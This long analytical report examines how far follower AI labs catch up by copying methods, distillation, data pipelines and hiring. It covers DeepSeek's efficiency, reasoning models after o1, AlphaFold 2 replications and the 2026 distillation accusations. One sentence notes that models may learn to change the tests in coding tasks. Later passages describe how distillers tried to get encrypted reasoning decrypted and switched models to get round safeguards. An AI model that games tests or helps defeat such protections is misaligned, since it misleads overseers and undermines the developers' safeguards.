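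A follower that copies a method doesn't have to find out for itself what works. But the leaders can copy too, since they can read DeepSeek's papers. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it. If that took three months, the leaders would have three months to move further ahead. Ho also cites research on ordinary companies in which a 10% rise in related firms' research spending raised a company's market value by 2 to 3%. An effect that small gives no reason to expect copying to offset a tenfold difference, though market value isn't a measure of AI capability.

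Ho thinks training on a stronger model's outputs looks most promising, and guesses that it could cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

Ho's conclusion is a judgment from patchy evidence, as Ho acknowledges. A follower can also combine the three methods. If copying halved the compute a follower needed and distillation cut it to a fifth, the two together would close a tenfold gap, provided the savings didn't overlap. They probably do overlap, since a model's outputs reveal some of what its developer learned, but nobody has measured by how much.

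Ho also thinks, tentatively, that Chinese laboratories haven't fallen much further behind because the compute gap hasn't changed much. But the lag might also be steady because followers copy each advance after about the same delay, which would keep them about as far behind even if the compute gap changed.

### DeepSeek's efficiency

DeepSeek is the best evidence that skill can make up for having fewer chips. It released V3 in December 2024 after a final training run on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which exchange data with one another more slowly than H100s do. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the full training took 2.79 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it isn't the full cost of developing V3.

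Much of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, or experts, and send each token to eight of them, plus one that handles every token. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active weight per token, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

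Using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's weights for every token would have taken 18 times as much computation. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model could match V3 with far fewer weights. Drawing on other studies, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that using only some of a model's weights for each token cuts the computation needed by about half.

Using the design well takes engineering skill. The experts are on different chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data. Ege Erdil estimates in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* that if all the data had gone over the slower network between machines, one of the several exchanges in each layer would have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run. DeepSeek's engineers had the chips calculate while data was in transit, and made tokens more likely to go to experts on nearby chips. Even so, the chips reached only about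 23% of their top speed. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with less precise, 8-bit numbers, and found a way to compress the model's working memory of earlier text.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding V3's true cost. Erdil thinks this is implausible, since the reported figures fit the model's design and the amount of training data. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately uses formulas built from known scaling laws to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported total. Standard theory can therefore explain V3's efficiency. Erdil notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and did much worse on benchmarks. He credits DeepSeek's newer methods and perhaps its better data.

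In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 to reason. Erdil estimates that the main stage of reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fifth of what V3's pretraining took. DeepSeek didn't report how many questions the model practiced on at each step, so Erdil assumed a number, and halving it would halve the estimate.

R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. DeepSeek reported scores for both on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI puts R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1's at 4 × 10²⁵. By those estimates, DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI with a tenth of the training compute, a gap that Ho doubts a laboratory can close.

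The o1 figure is a guess, however, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used little additional compute to teach it to reason. R1's costs are a weak check on that guess because the two models probably have different numbers of weights, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out. Developers also tend to publish benchmarks that favor their own models, so o1 may have been somewhat further ahead of R1 than the scores suggest.

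Timing also explains part of the difference. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, about seven months before V3. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, a lab that starts seven months later needs about half as much. That leaves a factor of about five to be explained by DeepSeek's own skill, what it learned from others, and errors in the o1 estimate. Erdil judged at the time that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency. If so, OpenAI could have trained a model like o1 with much less compute by the time R1 appeared.

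The tenfold comparison also covers only training. Experiments take most of a lab's research compute, and neither company has published how much it used on the experiments behind these models. DeepSeek may have saved even more compute on experiments, because OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models were worth building.

This is close to Ho's own reply. Reasoning may be a rare case of a new method valuable enough to make up for a tenfold gap, but OpenAI, which invented it, was not short of compute. Ho also thinks many claims about R1's low cost are exaggerated. The reply works better against the idea that a laboratory with few chips will overtake the leaders than against the idea that it can stay close behind them. DeepSeek did stay close, and doing so with the chips it had took unusual engineering skill.

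Its later models follow the same pattern. In April 2026, DeepSeek released V4, which handles long documents in a new way (DeepSeek, 2026). On a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth of the working memory. DeepSeek also trained the model on more than twice as much text as V3. DeepSeek estimates that it still trailed the leaders by a few months. More chips might have closed that gap, or the gap might be the time DeepSeek needed to work out what the leaders already knew.

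## How long does one laboratory take to copy another's methods?

The time rivals take to copy a method is a rough measure of how much know-how stayed inside the laboratory that invented it. If a rival takes a year to release a model whose training lasted three months, it probably spent much of the other nine months working out what the inventor already knew.

The measure has flaws. Rivals may have been working on the same idea already, which makes copying look faster than it was. The inventor may have used the method in secret for months before announcing it, so counting from the announcement understates the delay. And a rival may be slow only because it is short of chips.

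Copying time also depends on what the rival had to work from. It may have known only that the result was possible, or it may have read the method or hired people who had used it. The starting point is fairly clear in two cases: the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1, and an academic group's copy of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes.

### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on September 12, 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to work through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before answering, and that the model kept improving with more of this training. In an October talk hosted by OpenAI, three of its researchers described how o1 splits problems into steps and corrects its own errors. OpenAI didn't publish the algorithm, the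 training tasks or the way it graded the model's attempts. It also hid most of the model's reasoning from users, as Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* pointed out, so rivals couldn't read it or train on it.

Even so, other laboratories had reasoning models within months.

| Model | Developer | Date | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 20, 2024 | 10 weeks |
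| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 19, 2024 | 14 weeks |
| R1 and Kimi k1.5 | DeepSeek and Moonshot | January 20, 2025 | 19 weeks |
| Grok 3 mini | xAI | February 19, 2025 | 23 weeks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 24 weeks |

The early models were previews, so R1 and Kimi k1.5 better show when followers caught up. Pandaily's *Kimi k1.5* called Moonshot's model the first from outside OpenAI to match the full version of o1. OpenAI released that version in December, less than seven weeks earlier, but had reported its scores in September. OpenAI had also announced o3, its next reasoning model, by the time the two Chinese models came out.

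Anthropic may have been much faster than its release date suggests. Epoch AI's Anson Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, and he finds this believable. If so, working out the method took less than a tenth of the time between that announcement and the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the rest went into things like training, testing and deciding what to release. But Anthropic may already have had a similar project under way, in which case it would have spent the two weeks finishing its own work.

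The first followers probably benefited most from knowing that the approach worked. Before o1, a laboratory had to guess whether a big investment in reinforcement learning would produce good results. OpenAI showed that it did, and that more compute brought more improvement. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, in a paper on mathematics. DeepSeek may mainly have learned from o1 which of its own methods to scale up.

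Published methods helped later followers more. DeepSeek's paper on R1 explained how the company trained the model and described two approaches that had failed. One graded each step of the reasoning, and the other searched through possible steps as a chess program searches through moves. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used something similar, so laboratories that acted on the guess may have lost time.

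There is no public sign that DeepSeek or Moonshot hired anyone from the o1 team. American laboratories had ways besides hiring to learn about a competitor's methods. In Schneider and Hauser (2024), *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, the engineer Shawn Wang explains that ideas leak through "San Francisco parties", where people who once studied or worked together talk.

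OpenAI's lead in reasoning lasted months rather than years, even though the company published very little. But reasoning may be unusually easy to copy, because a laboratory can tell from a few math scores whether its version works. That is much harder with, say, a new way of filtering training data.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, from Google's sister company DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In late 2020 it won CASP14, a contest held every two years, by a huge margin. DeepMind described it in a brief talk on December 1, 2020, and published the paper and code on July 15, 2021. The same day, a team led from the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

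The Washington team therefore did its work without DeepMind's paper. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had developed an earlier prediction method, complained that DeepMind's talk was "almost entirely devoid of detail" (AlQuraishi, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*), but it did contain a handful of ideas. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five. For example, AlphaFold 2 used the raw sequences of related proteins instead of statistics about them, and DeepMind trained the whole system together, from those sequences to the final coordinates.

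The team didn't know how DeepMind had connected the parts, so it tried many ways of passing information between them. Its best design handled the sequence, the distances between amino acids and the three-dimensional coordinates in parallel, whereas AlphaFold 2 left the coordinates until last. So RoseTTAFold was a different system built from the same ideas. An automated contest was testing it by May 15, 2021, five and a half months after the talk.

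RoseTTAFold was still clearly less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Ho estimates from the published chart that RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a common measure of similarity to the true shape, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Baek and colleagues suggest that their hardware may explain the gap. Their chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so they used pieces totaling 260 amino acids. DeepMind also reported running several chips for days on a single prediction.

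Minkyung Baek offered another explanation in Portside's *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, a reprint of a *Nature* news story: "We don't have any deep-learning engineers in our lab." The team lacked both the hardware and the engineers, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more. Total training compute probably wasn't the main problem, since Ho estimates RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

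Knowing that the problem was solvable also made a big difference here. AlQuraishi had not expected such accuracy until the end of the decade. After seeing the results, he thought most of what remained was engineering, where experts know that a solution exists and roughly what it needs. An academic team then got most of the way to the same accuracy in months. It is hard to say how much of this came from the five ideas and how much from the proof that it could be done, because both came from the same talk.

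The first AlphaFold gives some idea of how much publishing a method helps others copy it. DeepMind presented it at the previous contest, in 2018, in enough detail that many groups could reproduce the results right away, according to AlQuraishi. But it was a smaller advance, so it would have been easier to copy even without that detail.

DeepMind published a full paper on AlphaFold 2, but its code didn't include the part needed to train the model, according to *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2024). The first public version that others could train was OpenFold, an academic project. Its paper appeared in November 2022, 16 months after DeepMind's, although the software came out earlier.

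OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2 almost exactly. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) compares the two on 90 targets from the next contest, where OpenFold scored 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. But the OpenFold team used AlphaFold 2's own weights to generate some of the training data, because training everything from scratch would have cost too much. The long delay also doesn't prove that the work was hard, since DeepMind had made its model free to use and scientists had less reason to hurry.

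In this case, a rough copy took about half a year with no published method and no hired staff, while a faithful copy took longer, even with access to the paper.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, while others keep their models closed and sell access. The best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies and trail the best closed models, so the lag between the two is a regular but crude measure of how long copying takes.

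*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026. The lag equals 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months.

The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model at cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of between four and seven months on cyber tasks that summer, down from between six and ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

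The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers train on the public questions or very similar tasks. Another is that testers often run open models through outside companies to keep private questions secret, and faulty setups at those companies can lower the scores. The analysis suggests that the lag on real work may be even longer, though this is speculation.

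These figures probably overstate how long the know-how needed to reach a given score stays secret, because some of the four months must come from open developers' shortage of chips. But the count starts when a closed model is released, and its developer may have had the model for some time by then.

A bigger problem is that a follower can match a model's scores without being able to make the next model. The investor Alessio Fanelli discusses with Schneider and Hauser the extreme case of a government stealing the weights of GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the model would have been about two years old by the time the government got it running, and the government would have had no way to produce a successor. Fanelli compares this to the Soviet chip industry, which could copy a finished chip much more easily than the process for making it.

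Distillation is a milder version of the same thing. Suppose two companies are both four months behind the leader. One trains mainly on the leader's outputs, while the other runs its own experiments and understands why its model works. If the leader stops selling access to its best models, the first company will soon get stuck and the second won't.

Most real followers are somewhere in between. MiniMax and Z.ai still pay for many experiments of their own, which suggests they can't get everything they need by copying. Ho also thinks a follower would have to build its own training environments and do its own reinforcement learning, because distillation alone is unlikely to produce broad reasoning ability.

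### What the papers leave out

A paper usually describes the design that worked and includes little about the ones that didn't. Suppose a laboratory tries ten ideas at $10 million each and one succeeds. That laboratory has spent $100 million, but a rival that reads the paper can copy the result for $10 million. For the next advance, the rival has to start from ten ideas again unless another paper is published. A laboratory whose researchers can rule out half of the ideas in advance will spend $50 million on each advance. Researchers develop that judgment partly by watching many experiments fail, and they can't get it from a single paper.

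Researchers also have to know which results from small models to believe. Anyone can now use the Olmo team's method for judging very small models, but a rival still has to find out how well the results predict the behavior of its own large models, trained on its own data. It can learn this only by training some large models and seeing where the predictions were wrong.

A laboratory must also be able to rescue a training run that goes wrong. Meta's researchers set out to match GPT-3, and in 2022 they published their logbook along with the model, OPT-175B. The accompanying paper, *OPT*, by Zhang, Roller and colleagues, describes about two months of training on 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team swapped out more than 100 machines.

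The model itself was also unstable. Its prediction error, which should fall fairly steadily, sometimes shot up instead. The team would then restart from an earlier saved copy, with training making smaller changes to the weights. Over time they learned to recognize which copies were healthy enough to restart from. At one point they switched to a simpler training algorithm, saw progress stall, and switched back.

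OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and main settings but was little help with problems like these. Someone who reads Meta's logbook learns several possible fixes, but probably not how to tell which one a new model needs.

Large runs also need several kinds of expert. Fanelli lists people who understand algorithms, people who build the software that connects the chips, and people who know the hardware. A researcher with a brilliant idea may be unable to use it without the others. Wang adds that some of this expertise is specific to particular data centers, such as those Microsoft built for OpenAI, and he doubts that a spy could steal much of it without the data center itself.

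### Laboratories with plenty of chips

Meta's Llama 4 shows that chips and published methods are sometimes not enough. DeepSeek's papers on V3 and R1 had been public for months when Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta was also one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips. It trained Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, on 32,000 of them, while DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048.

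The results were poor. On a coding benchmark from Aider, a programming tool, the mid-sized Llama 4 Maverick solved 16% of the tasks, while DeepSeek's V3 had solved 48%. Maverick did well on a popular site where users vote for the better of two answers, but Meta had entered a special version tuned for conversation. Meta never released Behemoth, and Ho mentions reports that the company discussed abandoning it for a closed model.

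*Meta Superintelligence* (2025), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes what went wrong. It reports that Meta saved compute by having the model read long texts in separate blocks, which hurt its reasoning, and that Meta lacked the tests that would have caught this early. Meta also changed how the model assigned tokens to experts midway through the run. Teams had competing ideas, nobody chose between them, and some design choices went into the big model without proper small-scale tests. This is an outsider's account, so the details may be wrong. If it is broadly right, Meta was short of coordination and of judgment about experiments, both of which are hard to get from DeepSeek's papers.

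Meta recovered within about a year. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scores 155 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, compared with 158 for GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's best model at the time. During that time Meta had hired many researchers from rivals and bought many more chips, so its recovery doesn't show which of the two it needed more.

Elon Musk's company xAI is a less dramatic example. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Yet Grok 4 scores 147, below GPT-5's 150. Both compute figures are speculative, the margins of error on the scores overlap, and OpenAI may have spent much more on experiments. Still, Ho thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

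The same figures also give some support to the view that compute matters most. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later its Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. With enough chips, a new company could get that close to the frontier even while using them less efficiently than its rivals.

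## How hard is a data pipeline to build or copy?

Researchers disagree about whether data will hold back AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that some expect good data to run short. Others think most new methods let a model learn more from the data it already has, which would make a shortage unlikely.

### Building a pipeline, step by step

Raw text is easy to get. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, gives away an archive of billions of web pages. Publishers and websites own much of the better material, but many will sell it. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay the forum site Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, which is little next to a frontier laboratory's compute bill. Taking text without permission can cost more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The scarce raw material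 at this step belongs to someone, and a laboratory can usually buy it within months.

Filtering the text and removing duplicates depend more on judgment, because sensible choices can turn out to be wrong. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, cleaned about 90 snapshots of Common Crawl. The team first removed pages that duplicated ones in other snapshots, but this barely helped. In one old snapshot, the 10% of the text that the team kept was worse for training than the 90% it deleted. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot worked much better.

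The same team tested how much improving the data helps when compute stays fixed. It had a Llama 3 model grade about 460,000 web pages for educational value, trained a small model to predict the grades, and used that model to score the whole collection. Then it discarded the lowest-scoring 92% or so of the text. The team trained two models of the same size, with under 2 billion weights, on 350 billion tokens each, one from the remaining educational pages and the other from the full collection. The first scored 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the second scored 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they scored 57% and 46%. Random guessing gets about 25% on either test, so the better data raised the margin over guessing by about half.

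Once a filtering recipe like this is public, a rival can apply it in weeks. Scoring the whole collection took about 6,000 chip-hours, or $12,000 at $2 an hour. The gain for frontier models may be different, because the models tested were small and the filter favored pages that resemble exam material.

Choosing the mixture also takes judgment, and the choice is harder to copy because the best mixture depends on the model and the developer's other data. A rival that learned a laboratory used 20% code wouldn't know whether 20% was right for its own model. It could quickly rent chips for the experiments, but it would also need people who knew which experiments to run.

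Laboratories also pay experts to write good answers and grade a model's attempts. Skilled labor is the scarce input, but laboratories can get it quickly through specialized firms that recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers by the hour. One of these firms, Mercor, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. The laboratory still has to decide what work to request, because a lawyer can tell whether a contract is well drafted but not whether a thousand more graded contracts would improve the model.

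Synthetic data is text written by models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that it is arguably the most useful method AI researchers have for improving models day to day. Making it takes a lot of compute, since a model may process a large amount of text to produce a few good examples. A laboratory without enough chips can get the text quickly by paying to use another company's model, but it's hard to know which text will help. Researchers have often found that training on a particular model's outputs made their own model worse.

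Training environments need programmers to write the tasks and automatic graders, and people who can judge whether a model could pass the grader without solving the task. For example, if a coding task counts as solved whenever the tests pass, a model may learn to change the tests. The tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because a model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails. A laboratory can buy thousands of tasks within months, but it has to train on them to find out which ones teach skills that carry over to other work.

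Learning from the product's own users is the hardest step to buy. Their conversations show what they want, where the model fails and which answers they accept. A new company has few such conversations, and attracting users takes time even if the product is free. But there are shortcuts. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also suggests that the electronics maker Xiaomi may have offered one of its models free partly to collect sessions with developers.

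### Suppliers that serve several laboratories

Spending on experts and environments has become large. In September 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion on data that year, including experts and environments, and $8 billion a year by 2030. It also reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following twelve months, which would be about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025.

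Some of the largest suppliers serve several rival labs at once. Surge AI's customers included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters, Surge had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI had $870 million.

A shared supplier makes it harder for a laboratory to keep an advantage in data. Suppose a laboratory pays $10 million for a set of legal tasks, and $8 million of that goes on working out what makes a good task. The supplier can then make a similar set for a rival for little more than $2 million. The laboratory can forbid the supplier by contract from reselling the tasks themselves, but it can't make the supplier's staff forget what they learned. The supplier may also learn about the laboratory's plans from its orders. If the laboratory suddenly asks for 10,000 accounting tasks, the supplier can guess what its next model is meant to do.

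Laboratories seem to take this risk seriously. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. Reuters reported that Google, which had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, was preparing to move its work elsewhere, and that Scale's customers worried about exposing their research priorities to Meta. OpenAI stopped working with Scale. These companies' willingness to drop such a large supplier suggests that they could get expert labor elsewhere and cared more about keeping their plans secret.

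### Distillation

A rival can skip much of this work through distillation, which means training on the outputs of a finished model. In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models generally don't reveal all these probabilities, so rivals collect the teacher's written answers and train on those. The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer.

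DeepSeek tested this openly with its own model, R1, by training several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. Epoch AI assumes about 5,000 tokens per example, which gives 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text used to train Olmo 3. The table shows the results on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

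| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-weight student scored fairly close to its teacher, R1, which has 671 billion weights in total. Smaller students lost more, especially on the harder tests. The smallest kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, and on GPQA it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

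DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples. That version scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one. For a model of this size, learning from a strong model's examples worked much better than reinforcement learning and took less compute, though someone had to train the strong model first.

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the skill. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 cut the initial training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by a factor of hundreds or more. Evidence on broader abilities is weaker. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its pipeline, so it can't account for the whole saving. OpenAI's small "mini" models are probably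 distilled from larger ones. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that run thousands of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. Anthropic's September report, which covered seven Chinese labs, gave much larger counts.

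| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |

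It's hard to say how much the student models learned from this. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have taken 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times as many tokens as DeepSeek used to distill R1. In Interconnects, Lambert estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since the Olmo team used only 20 billion tokens to train its model to imitate worked answers. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens at 10,000 tokens each, but many may have been shorter.

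Not every exchange became training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. The rest served its customers, and would be better evidence of a chip shortage or a weaker model than of distillation.

A rival that has its collection system ready can start learning from a new model almost as soon as it comes out. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

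In a September advisory, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

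DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory from the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the commerce ministry's argument that distillation is common practice, including among American companies.

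In July, a White House adviser claimed that Moonshot had distilled American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied on X that Fable 5 had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The short gap is a good reason to doubt that K3 relied heavily on Fable 5, but it isn't conclusive. Some people had access to Fable 5 before restrictions on it took effect on June 12, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026), and developers can add distilled data late in training. Xian's reply also doesn't address older models. Anthropic's September report mostly describes Moonshot using Claude Opus, which had been available for longer.

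Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these laboratories and supports restrictions on chip sales to China. A little independent evidence comes from researchers who compared the words that different models overuse. Their results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this method.

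### What a copied model leaves out

A laboratory that distills a model still has to do its own reinforcement learning. The model being trained has to make its own attempts at tasks, and generating them takes most of the compute. Lambert therefore expected distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning became more important. He still doubts that distillation is crucial to the post-training of the Chinese models, and thinks their developers have excellent reinforcement learning systems of their own.

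But a teacher model can help with reinforcement learning in other ways. Anthropic alleged in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade its model's attempts. The September report adds that Alibaba used Claude to help develop training environments, Z.ai used it to write tasks and tests, and Xiaomi used it to reconstruct the coding environments behind its users' sessions. If these allegations are true, the laboratories were getting some of the labor and judgment that go into a pipeline, as well as the data it produces. They still needed chips to run their own models' attempts.

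Distillation also partly makes up for a shortage of chips. Lambert points out that some Chinese laboratories have more money than they can spend on research compute, because they can't get enough chips. Paying for answers from an American model lets them use chips in someone else's data center. He thinks getting access to a banned model is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. Anthropic replies that large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips, so export controls limit distillation too.

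A company can make its model less useful for distillation by hiding the teacher model's reasoning. Anthropic measured the effect by training models on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8, according to the Chinese journalist 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A model trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. If the two models were otherwise trained the same way, hiding the full reasoning made the student model fail 44% more often.

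Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but developers have to send it back with each new message so that Claude can continue its work. A distiller could change the earlier messages to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. *Preserved thinking* explains how Anthropic now blocks this. Its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, reject old reasoning if anything before it has changed, and accept it only from the account that produced it or a linked account. Several slightly older models apply the rule against changes only to accounts opened since the end of August 2026.

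In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that its new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The remainder might still be useful to a determined laboratory. One percent of Alibaba's alleged exchanges is 1.5 million. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 15 billion tokens, almost four times what DeepSeek used to distill R1.

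Distillers can also switch to copying a different model. Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up on copying Fable 5's hacking skills because of its safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model. One company therefore can't prevent distillation alone while its competitors sell models that are nearly as good. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, and the other American companies tighten their defenses too, Chinese models trained from late 2026 onward should fall further behind. If they stay only a few months behind, their developers' own pipelines were probably better than the accusations imply.

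## What happens when researchers change laboratories?

If a few researchers carry the knowledge that matters most, a laboratory that hires them should improve, and the one they leave should fall behind. This is hard to check. Researchers like to join laboratories that are already improving and might have done just as well without them. A frontier model takes many months to develop, so the effect of a move may not show for a year or more. And companies that spend heavily on people usually buy more chips at the same time.

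### Meta's hiring in 2025

Meta is a good test because it already had plenty of chips when it went looking for researchers. After Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025, Meta hired Alexandr Wang from Scale AI to run a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. That summer the group recruited more than a dozen researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They included Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became the group's chief scientist, and Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites reports that Meta offered leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million each.

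At least two of Meta's recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks, and in October Meta laid off more than 600 people from its AI division. So Meta changed its organization as well as hiring new people, and either could have helped.

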